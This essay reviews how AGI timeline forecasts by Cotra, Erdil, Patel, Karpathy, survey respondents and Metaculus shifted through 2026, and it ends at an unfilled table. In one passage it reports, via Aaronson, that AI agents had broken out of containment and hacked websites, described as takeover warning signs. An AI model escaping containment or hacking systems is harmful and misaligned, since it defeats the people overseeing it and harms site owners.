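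In January 2026 Cotra made new predictions, including one about "time horizons". METR, the research group where she now works, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February a new model reached about twelve hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

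She admitted the mistake within weeks in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), calling her software forecasts "much too conservative" and raising her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She also suggested that progress might speed up from there, because a team can split a six-month project into pieces but can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If AI agents can split up projects the same way, one that handles two-week tasks reliably might make steady progress on a project of any size. She doubted this would work completely, because people on a team also benefit from understanding the whole project.

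Planned Obsolescence had given about an 80% chance that, at the end of 2026, AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The mathematical results OpenAI released in October make that prediction look wrong.

Cotra gave AI a 10% chance of almost fully automating AI research during 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance to an AI that beats the best human expert in every field. In 2022 she had also given about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, under a definition that research automation would roughly satisfy. The later forecast is far more aggressive because the 10% covers one year instead of about four.

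### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* on the forum LessWrong. Another post there had claimed a more than 30% chance that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000.

Their list of milestones included:

- over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects
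- over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- over 80% on difficult programming problems
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run of enormous size or cost
- a robot that can load and unload a dishwasher about as fast as a person

They bet at even odds that no more than one item on the list would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a second version with a 2030 deadline and odds of three to one in their favour. Two people accepted.

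Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose the bet, and explained in a separate post how his views had changed. He conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both did so long before the deadline, and later results supported their decisions. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a set of MATH problems in September 2024, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

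They had chosen milestones that they thought would come late in a world with short timelines, but several came early. Losing the bet showed that they had underestimated how fast AI would master tests with clear answers. Most of the milestones, though, had little to do with running a business or a laboratory, so someone could lose the bet and still reasonably expect AGI to take decades, as Besiroglu apparently did. In April 2025, sixteen months after conceding, he and Erdil argued for long timelines on Patel's podcast.

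### Is Erdil's 2040 earlier than his "30 years"?

Patel called the April 2025 episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which suggests 2055, but the description gives the guests' timelines as "2045+", or at least 20 years. Measuring from the title therefore adds as much as ten years to any later shift.

Erdil argued that each large increase in the computation used for training had brought one or two major new abilities, such as playing games, then using language, then reasoning. AI still lacked several others, including working on its own for long periods and using common sense in unfamiliar situations. But developers could increase computation only by a factor of perhaps a thousand or ten thousand before the cost became too large a share of the economy. Progress would then slow, so if AI needed more new abilities than the remaining growth could supply, the last of them would come late.

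He and Besiroglu also doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. Both men expected AI to eventually make the economy grow explosively, so they disagreed with people who gave early dates mostly about speed. That April they and Barnett also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, which gave them little commercial reason to say it would take decades.

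Erdil had changed his forecasts by November 2026. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's 2025 forecast of "2045+" referred mainly to AI that could replace a remote worker. If "full automation" means the same thing, his median moved at least five years earlier. If it also covers physical work, the real shift is larger, because he now expects a harder achievement at an earlier date. In either case his forecast moved earlier, but the exact size of the shift is unknown because "2045+" has no upper limit.

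His view of an intelligence explosion seems to have changed more. Patel wrote in his description of the 2025 episode that the guests did not find one plausible, but Erdil now gives it a 20% chance within about two years, or more than 10% a year. If an explosion would quickly lead to full automation, his 2040 median implies a chance of about 4% a year after 2028. A forecaster who expects rapid growth in computation to end soon should give roughly this pattern, with a high chance at first and a lower one later, so part of Erdil's original argument may still underlie his new numbers.

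### Hanson's centuries

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reached a much later date by asking specialists about the past. In 2012 he described asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. The typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way, with no sign of speeding up. At that rate the whole distance would take:

20 years / 0.10 = 200 years

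20 years / 0.05 = 400 years

Hanson's estimate puts human-level AI between about 2210 and 2410. He repeated it in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of "ems", computer copies of individual human brains. He thought ems might come within about a century. He held both estimates at once, for different routes to machine intelligence, so the shorter one does not mean he had cut the first by a hundred years or more.

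The method has an advantage over asking for dates, since researchers know more about what their field has done than about what it will do. But it assumes steady progress, so it fails when a field speeds up, as translation, conversation and programming have since 2012. Repeating the survey in those subfields today would produce a much shorter estimate. Hanson has continued to expect a long wait since ChatGPT, and has argued that a falling world population could slow innovation before AGI is developed. That is a new reason to expect a late date, but it doesn't justify the earlier estimate's assumption of steady progress.

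### Do repeated revisions in one direction show an error?

If a forecaster expects to believe next year that AGI is more likely by 2036, she should believe it now. In symbols, for any event:

chance today = average of the possible chances tomorrow

A long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the forecaster could have predicted the next change and made it sooner. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Cotra's report. He thought that nobody knew the date, but that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

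However, the rule is about the average change, and a well-calibrated forecaster can often predict the direction of the next one. Suppose that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, and an experiment next year has one chance in ten of working. Success would raise the figure to 60%, and failure would lower it to 10%:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

The forecaster isn't making a mistake if she knows she will probably revise downwards, because the rare upward revision would be large enough to balance the likely downward ones. Medians don't follow this rule. They tend to move later as years pass, so a run of revisions to earlier dates is more surprising than a run to later ones.

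A run of revisions in the same direction can still be bad luck. The 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect, but events that unlikely do happen. If evidence of fast progress arrives gradually, even a perfect forecaster will revise in the same direction for several years. The revisions by Cotra, Barnett and Erdil also don't count as three separate failures, because all three watched the same models improve and talked to many of the same people, and two of them worked together.

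Cotra's case offers better evidence of a real mistake in 2020 than the run of revisions itself. Her 2022 revision was mostly not based on new events, so she could have made much of it two years earlier. She also said that she had an incentive to revise too slowly. Yudkowsky had argued, without relying on new data, that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method before then. Astral Codex Ten notes that he was wrong to expect a new method by now, but right that both possibilities pointed to an earlier date.

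Several forecasters with early dates moved them later in 2025, so it doesn't follow that people should now subtract a few years from any forecast. Eli Lifland's median fell from about 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2033 by July after he and his colleagues corrected errors in their model. Kokotajlo's median also moved later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put less weight on very short timelines after GPT-5, and estimated that at the current pace AI would need about four more years to do month-long tasks reliably.

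Cotra's own errors also changed direction. She overestimated AI progress on most benchmarks in 2025 and underestimated software agents in early 2026. Anyone who had concluded from 2020 and 2022 that she was always too cautious, and so raised her 2025 benchmark forecasts, would have made most of them less accurate.

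## What happened to dates that rested on missing abilities or slow adoption?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Eleven months earlier, he had put AGI a decade or two away. He had never doubted that LLMs were powerful, but he gave late dates because they could not learn on the job. Rapid progress in mathematics persuaded him that AI would soon do the research needed to fix that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected a long wait because people and institutions take decades to absorb a new technology. A more capable model doesn't remove that obstacle, and their view has changed much less.

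### An employee who never improves

By June 2025, Patel (2025) had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and he rated them five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve by noticing small mistakes and learning what the boss liked. The LLMs improved a little within a session but lost those gains when it ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played.

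Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Without it, Patel thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. He gave two dates at even odds:

- 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week
- 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does

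He saw no obvious way to build the second kind of AI, but he chose 2032 because seven years is a long time in this field. GPT-1 had come out only seven years before.

Like Erdil, he thought growth in training computation would have to slow, so he expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030. In July he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the notes for the Limitless Podcast's *The Scaling Era of AI is Here* (2025). If he meant the same thing by AGI as by learning on the job, the two statements are consistent. A 50% chance by 2032 implies a yearly chance of about 9% over seven years, and a rise to 60% by 2040 implies a yearly chance of under 3% over the next eight.

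One of the writers of *AI 2027* commented on the June essay that he and Patel hardly disagreed about the tax milestone, but that he expected continual learning by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could write code better than any person, research would speed up so much that a breakthrough that seemed due in 2032 would come later in the year AI reached that level.

Patel (2025) rejected that argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI, which people had been seeking for most of a century. He compared the idea to the joke about the business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume.

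In the December essay, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, or until 2030 to 2035. That range includes his earlier date of 2032, so his forecast had not clearly changed. He put AGI itself "in the next decade or two" and defined it as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected to raise his standard for AGI again, predicting that by 2030 AI companies would have made real progress on learning and he would be saying that some further ability was missing. He thought this was reasonable because in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work, and Gemini 3 had not done so.

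### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, gave Patel a similar date in October 2025. The Dwarkesh Podcast published the interview as *AGI is still a decade away*, which implies about 2035. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, paraphrases him as saying that he had 15 years of experience with predictions, averaged things out, and "it feels like a decade to me."

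Karpathy explained why he expected progress to be slow. He called reaching 90% reliability in a demonstration the first nine. Going from 90% to 99% takes roughly the same amount of work, as does going from 99% to 99.9%. In his five years at Tesla, the company achieved two or three nines.

The nines matter most in long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. The chance of finishing is:

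0.9^50 = about 0.5%

0.99^50 = about 61%

0.999^50 = about 95%

At Tesla's pace, four more nines of reliability would take between about seven and ten years. Karpathy did not derive his estimate of a decade this way, but it is about what one gets by assuming that AI agents need as much polishing as self-driving software. Many agents probably need less, because their mistakes are easier to undo than a car crash. A coding agent, for example, can rewrite a program that fails its tests.

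Marcus took Karpathy's ten-year estimate as a sign of discouragement, but Karpathy wrote on X soon after the interview that ten years should be a very bullish timeline for AGI and seemed less so only in comparison with the hype. Mowshowitz, who expects AI to advance quickly, thought a decade was "an eternity" to wait for useful agents, but found the estimate less strange if Karpathy meant full AGI.

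### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Karpathy spoke near the low point of a swing in expectations about AGI, which the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours described in a podcast episode recorded in January 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models had raised expectations a year earlier. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis thought it was probably three to five years away. In the second half of 2025, many people moved their dates later again.

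The episode's host gave several technical reasons. Developers had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, but it mostly did not. A model that had become much better at algebra still could not reliably book a flight. More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute is feasible, but there are not enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use.

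The training was also inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages attempting a hard problem and learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as efficient as learning to predict text. He based that estimate on limited data from early reasoning models.

During 2025, the Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved 28 months later, from July 2031 to November 2033. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year, the date would have moved 12 months just because a year had passed. The remaining 16 months better measure how much the disappointments of 2025 affected the forecast.

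Within weeks, the host had to add an update saying that experts were shortening their timelines again, after new models came out in early February 2026 and programmers discovered over the winter what Claude Code could do. He suspected that both this swing and the previous one had gone too far. He was also unsure that the technology was improving any faster. Agents might have just become good enough to be worth using, which would look like a jump even if progress was steady.

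In January he said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, but that it began to look plausible for 2029 or 2030. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was a more than 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has both inside knowledge and a commercial interest, though he called his view a reluctant one.

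### Mathematics as evidence

Patel says he changed his mind between roughly August and November 2026, and he gives progress in mathematics as a major reason. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and early in 2026 they began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which perhaps nobody had seriously tried. Then an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, including this one.

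More results followed, including hundreds from OpenAI's unreleased model and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ten days after Patel's essay, Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for their field's most famous open question (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

These results are unusually good evidence in one respect, because skeptics had named them in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even the most conservative computer scientists would have listed the warning signs they expected before an AI takeover: AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. By September 2026 both had happened. A skeptic who chose this test and now dismisses it should explain what was wrong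 with it, though a test chosen in advance can be a bad one, as chess was.

Patel's inference from mathematics to AGI has five steps:

1. AI went from school competitions to a Millennium Prize problem in about two years.
2. It did so through persistence and by connecting ideas from many fields, on problems whose answers can be checked.
3. AI research rewards the same strengths, because a company mainly needs to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model.
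4. AI will therefore match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
5. Such AI will compress years of progress into one, and soon afterwards AI will match the best experts in every field.

He supports the third step with the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its main ingredient, attention, was already in use. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined the parts two years earlier, and a tireless searcher who had read everything might have done so.

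For the fourth, Patel cites what is already happening inside the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. After three months inside Anthropic, METR found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably explained most of the difference.

Patel later quantified the fifth step. He expects as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. That sixfold speed-up is much larger than the doubling METR found, and METR's figure covers only tasks that someone had already defined clearly.

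### Is AI research as easy to check as a proof?

Most of the 2026 results answer questions that people had asked. Ord wrote that there was "very little evidence" that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agreed that AI had done best at the parts of mathematics where checking is easy, such as finding counterexamples. But he countered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He also argued that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies would be delighted with a thousand small improvements and no theory, while mathematicians want to understand, so inventing group theory mattered more to them than settling a thousand conjectures.

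Mathematicians have made a similar distinction between output and understanding. In *The End of Mathematics* (August 2026), Litt described the start of "a massive explosion of mathematical outputs". He also imagined, but did not predict, a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and the subject stalls anyway. In an earlier interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, Patel discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one. No training method can use a reward that takes that long to arrive.

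Cindy Wu, a reader, raised a more serious problem with the third step. Somebody has to define a score worth improving before a machine can improve it, and she thought that turning vague ideas into measures a model can't game is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not trained on and how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. Another would be whether a model trained only on pre-1700 writing could work out general relativity.

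Patel had also paid for a study of how training on text improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the gains than better network designs, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate more. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in any other subject, so AI might take it over. But the study used public datasets, and companies also pay doctors and other specialists to write training material, as Patel had stressed the previous December.

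GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, one of his measures, evidently did not show whether it could learn a job, which is the ability he cares about. The model mastered nearly all of the benchmark's unfamiliar games in September, yet in November Patel complained that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor".

Another difference is that a computer can check a formal proof conclusively and at little cost, but a company has to train a large model on scarce chips to find out whether a training recipe works at full size. Small experiments help, though some methods that work on small models fail on big ones. In 2025, Erdil doubted an intelligence explosion for this reason, and in November 2026 he still thought one unlikely before 2029.

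### What Patel did not take back

In the same replies, Patel said he had been one of the main people arguing for a year and a half that the lack of basic learning abilities limits what models can do at work. He still believes this, but he changed his mind about which comes first.

In December 2025, he thought that AI would have to learn as people do before it could take over AI research. By November 2026, he thought it could take over the research first and that continual learning would be one of the results. The *AI 2027* writer had made this argument to him seventeen months earlier, and he had later called it "super implausible" before changing his mind. He acknowledged the change in the first lines of his essay and gave his reasons, which few of the other skeptics have done.

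The new date therefore depends on automated research. If AI turns out to be poor at choosing experiments, or chips hold it back, people will have to solve continual learning at their own speed, and the mathematics results don't show that they will do so before 2032.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its transformative effects to take decades. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in research need not speed up adoption.

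In slides about *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan shortened the answer to "Over decades." If that means at least two decades, the effects would arrive in 2045 or later. But this is a date for changes in the economy and society, and the pair gave none for AGI. They offered this timeline as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. They also rejected "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and called superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

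In December 2025, Patel dismissed the slow-adoption explanation as "cope", an excuse for models that are not good enough. He argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and that an AI worker able to read a company's files in minutes would fit in faster. The comparison works well for ordinary office jobs, but less well for medicine or law, where someone has to hold a licence and take the blame for mistakes. It is also limited by scale, because no country has ever admitted a billion skilled immigrants in a year.

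In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do. For instance, AI may discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They now add that the analysis should start there, and that someone should ask how to make trials faster. Their four-thesis summary of their worldview gives no timescale and no longer includes the word "decades".

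Their treatment of automated AI research has changed more. In 2025 they rejected fast takeoff, so they saw no need to imagine a world beyond the one they had described. In 2026 they wrote that they take AI automating AI research seriously, "precisely because" their model of progress differs from the usual one, and that they want early warning of its effects. They could want that warning even if they thought the effects unlikely, so this is mostly a change in what they study, and they did not present it as a concession.

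*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports two case studies. In each, researchers gave AI agents the central question of a good unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The paper's own authors then graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

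Two papers is a small sample, and the tests came before GPT-6 Astra. Still, the agents failed at the step Patel's argument depends on most. They could carry out experiments but could not yet turn them into research that experts accepted, which resembles the gap Ord described in mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly, so later results should show whether the gap is closing.

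### There and back

| Stated | Who | What they said | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects will take decades | 2045 or later, for effects |
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds of AI that learns any white-collar job as people do by 2032 | 2032 |
| July 2025 | Patel | 60% chance of AGI by 2040 | Median before 2040 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | AGI is about a decade away | About 2035 |
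| December 2025 | Patel | AGI in the next decade or two | 2035 to 2045 |
| Early 2026, as he recalled it | Patel | Superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away | Roughly 2032 or later |
| November 2026 | Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers in a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 | About 2028, then 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Human and organisational change will set the pace | None |

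The size of Patel's change depends on the starting point. From December 2025 to November 2026, his predicted date moved at least five years earlier, and perhaps fifteen. From June 2025 to November 2026, it moved from 2032 to 2030. This two-year shift somewhat understates the change, because seventeen months had passed and his November 2026 target, matching the best experts, is harder to reach. But in his June 2025 essay, Patel had also called superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". His range was always wide, and he stressed different parts of it at different times.

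Kokotajlo's predicted date had slipped from 2027 to December 2030 by January 2026, but that November Patel reported that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. This was the year he had started with, though the wait had shrunk from five years in 2022 to about one. A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance would have moved the date four years later over that time, so returning to 2027 still required a lot of encouraging evidence.

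In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR's report from inside Anthropic set off the November round of revisions. He thought most of the revisions were in the right direction, but that many people were catching up with news they should have absorbed months before. Others, he thought, were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He put the odds of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 at a little under half.

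The revisions are not independent, because forecasters read the same report and many of them talk to the same people. In September 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *Where I stand on RSI* that the competitive culture around the San Francisco AI companies amplifies any worry about AI. He recalled the loud warnings of 2023 and 2024, and noted that the main risks people feared then did not arrive on the dates they forecast.

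## Did skeptics' dates move more than everyone else's?

Most groups that forecast AGI moved to earlier dates between 2016 and 2026, whether or not they had ever doubted deep learning. Yann LeCun moved his date at least 34 years earlier, more than twice as far as AI researchers in general but about as far as the forecasters on Metaculus. Only four other skeptics have given two dates close enough in meaning to compare. Three of them moved their dates a few years earlier, and Rodney Brooks moved his a century later.

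### Eighteen guesses from 2018

Martin Ford asked all 23 people he interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* to guess the year by which AGI, or human-level AI, would have at least a 50% chance of existing. He called this a very informal survey. Eighteen people answered, but only Ray Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford name them. Kurzweil's guess of 2029 was the earliest, and Brooks's guess of 2200 was the latest. The average was 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*. Brooks's reply to Kurzweil's date was "Nonsense", according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018).

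Removing Brooks's guess alone from the 18 lowers the average to about 2093. That is also the midpoint of the "50 years" and "100 years" that LeCun mentioned to Ford, so LeCun's dates were ordinary for this group in 2018.

The answer also depends on who is asked. In the same year, two AI companies polled attendees at a Prague conference on human-level AI. Most expected it "sooner rather than later", according to the World Economic Forum (2018). People who attend such a conference are more likely than most to think human-level AI is close.

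### The same question, seven years apart

Ford didn't repeat his poll, so it gives a starting point but doesn't show how predictions changed. The best source for that is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) received answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone actually replaces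 the workers.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, as described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2019, 296 researchers answered a similar survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), with a slightly easier target of almost all economically relevant tasks.

| Survey | Researchers | Even odds of machines better at every task | Even odds of machines better at every occupation |
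|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (almost all tasks) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that includes GPT-3. It then moved 13 years in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but this can't explain the change, because researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

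It is less clear what the researchers had changed their minds about. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. For the 32 tasks on both lists, the expected date moved only one year earlier between 2022 and 2023. Of the 18 tasks that were also on the 2016 list, 15 had later dates than in 2016. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move, but a one-year cut to a wait of under ten years is still proportionally smaller than a 13-year cut to one of nearly forty. ChatGPT may have persuaded researchers that a single system could become very general without persuading them that most individual skills would arrive much sooner.

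Forecasts differed more between researchers than they changed over time. In 2016, researchers who had gone to university in Asia put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 30 years away, while those who had gone in North America put it 74 years away. That 44-year gap is more than three times the shift between 2022 and 2023. How often researchers were cited and how long they had been in the field made no noticeable difference to their forecasts.

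In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own areas had covered since they began working in them. The median projection from the answers was 19 years. Robin Hanson had earlier used a version of this question to project a wait of two to four centuries.

### Why full automation comes decades later

In 2023, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. This is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too, or will very soon. The gap between the two dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

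Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the researchers who got the task question had to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Those who got the occupation question had to start by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do.

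The second difference seems more important. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about tasks in general. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to face a conflict between their own answers.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the researchers named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave its chance of arriving within certain numbers of years. The first method put the 50% date at 2040, 17 years away, and the second put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. A single survey date could therefore easily be ten years out in either direction, but the change between two surveys is more trustworthy because both used the same wording. Even the 2057 date from the 2023 survey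 was earlier than the combined date from 2022.

### Superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for four months of forecasting and debate about catastrophic risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the results. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

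Among the participants who also answered a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. The median expert gave 3%, about 46% and 86%. If the probability rises at a constant rate between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts.

Some people ignore these figures because ChatGPT came out just after the tournament. In a reply under *The case for AGI by 2030*, the essay's author gives them little weight because expected dates have moved much earlier since then. That is a good reason to want newer forecasts, but it would be circular to dismiss a group because other people have since changed their minds.

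The Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel of experts and superforecasters in June 2025. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 their median date for AGI was 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on grading AGI forecasts, a system must beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, to meet the panel's definition of AGI.

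Two features of the question make 2050 hard to compare with a plain arrival date. Panelists named the year when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it first does. Their answers also assume that this happens before 2100, and anyone who doubts that has a later median than the one they gave. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

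The panel's shorter-term forecasts have been too cautious so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, and it did so in April.

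AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published a model's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, but so were most of the researchers he disagrees with about deep learning.

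People who expected AGI soon did somewhat better. The AI Futures Project ran an open survey for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and worries about its consequences. The participants' median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts is modest support for the 2030 date, since someone could predict the same scores and still think AGI needs something that benchmarks don't measure.

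### Metaculus, 2020 to 2026

Metaculus lets anyone make forecasts and scores them on accuracy, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. Its main AGI question requires one system to pass a Turing test, show robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge and programming, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. A second question, about "weakly general" AI, has less demanding criteria.

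Sources disagree about the starting median for Metaculus's main AGI question. The newsletter *AGI Timelines* gives 2060 in 2020, and the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues gives about 2070. According to Grace and colleagues, the median had fallen to 2039 by 2023 and to 2031 by 2025. It had moved later, to November 2033, by the end of 2025, but was 2031 again in February 2026. In the second half of 2026, the median was 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

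The median forecast on the weaker question moved faster in 2026, from June 2028 in a June Metaculus listing to September 2027 a few months later. More people had joined by then, so newcomers may account for part of the change.

### The skeptics beside the field

| Who | Earlier date (and when they gave it) | Later date (and when they gave it) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
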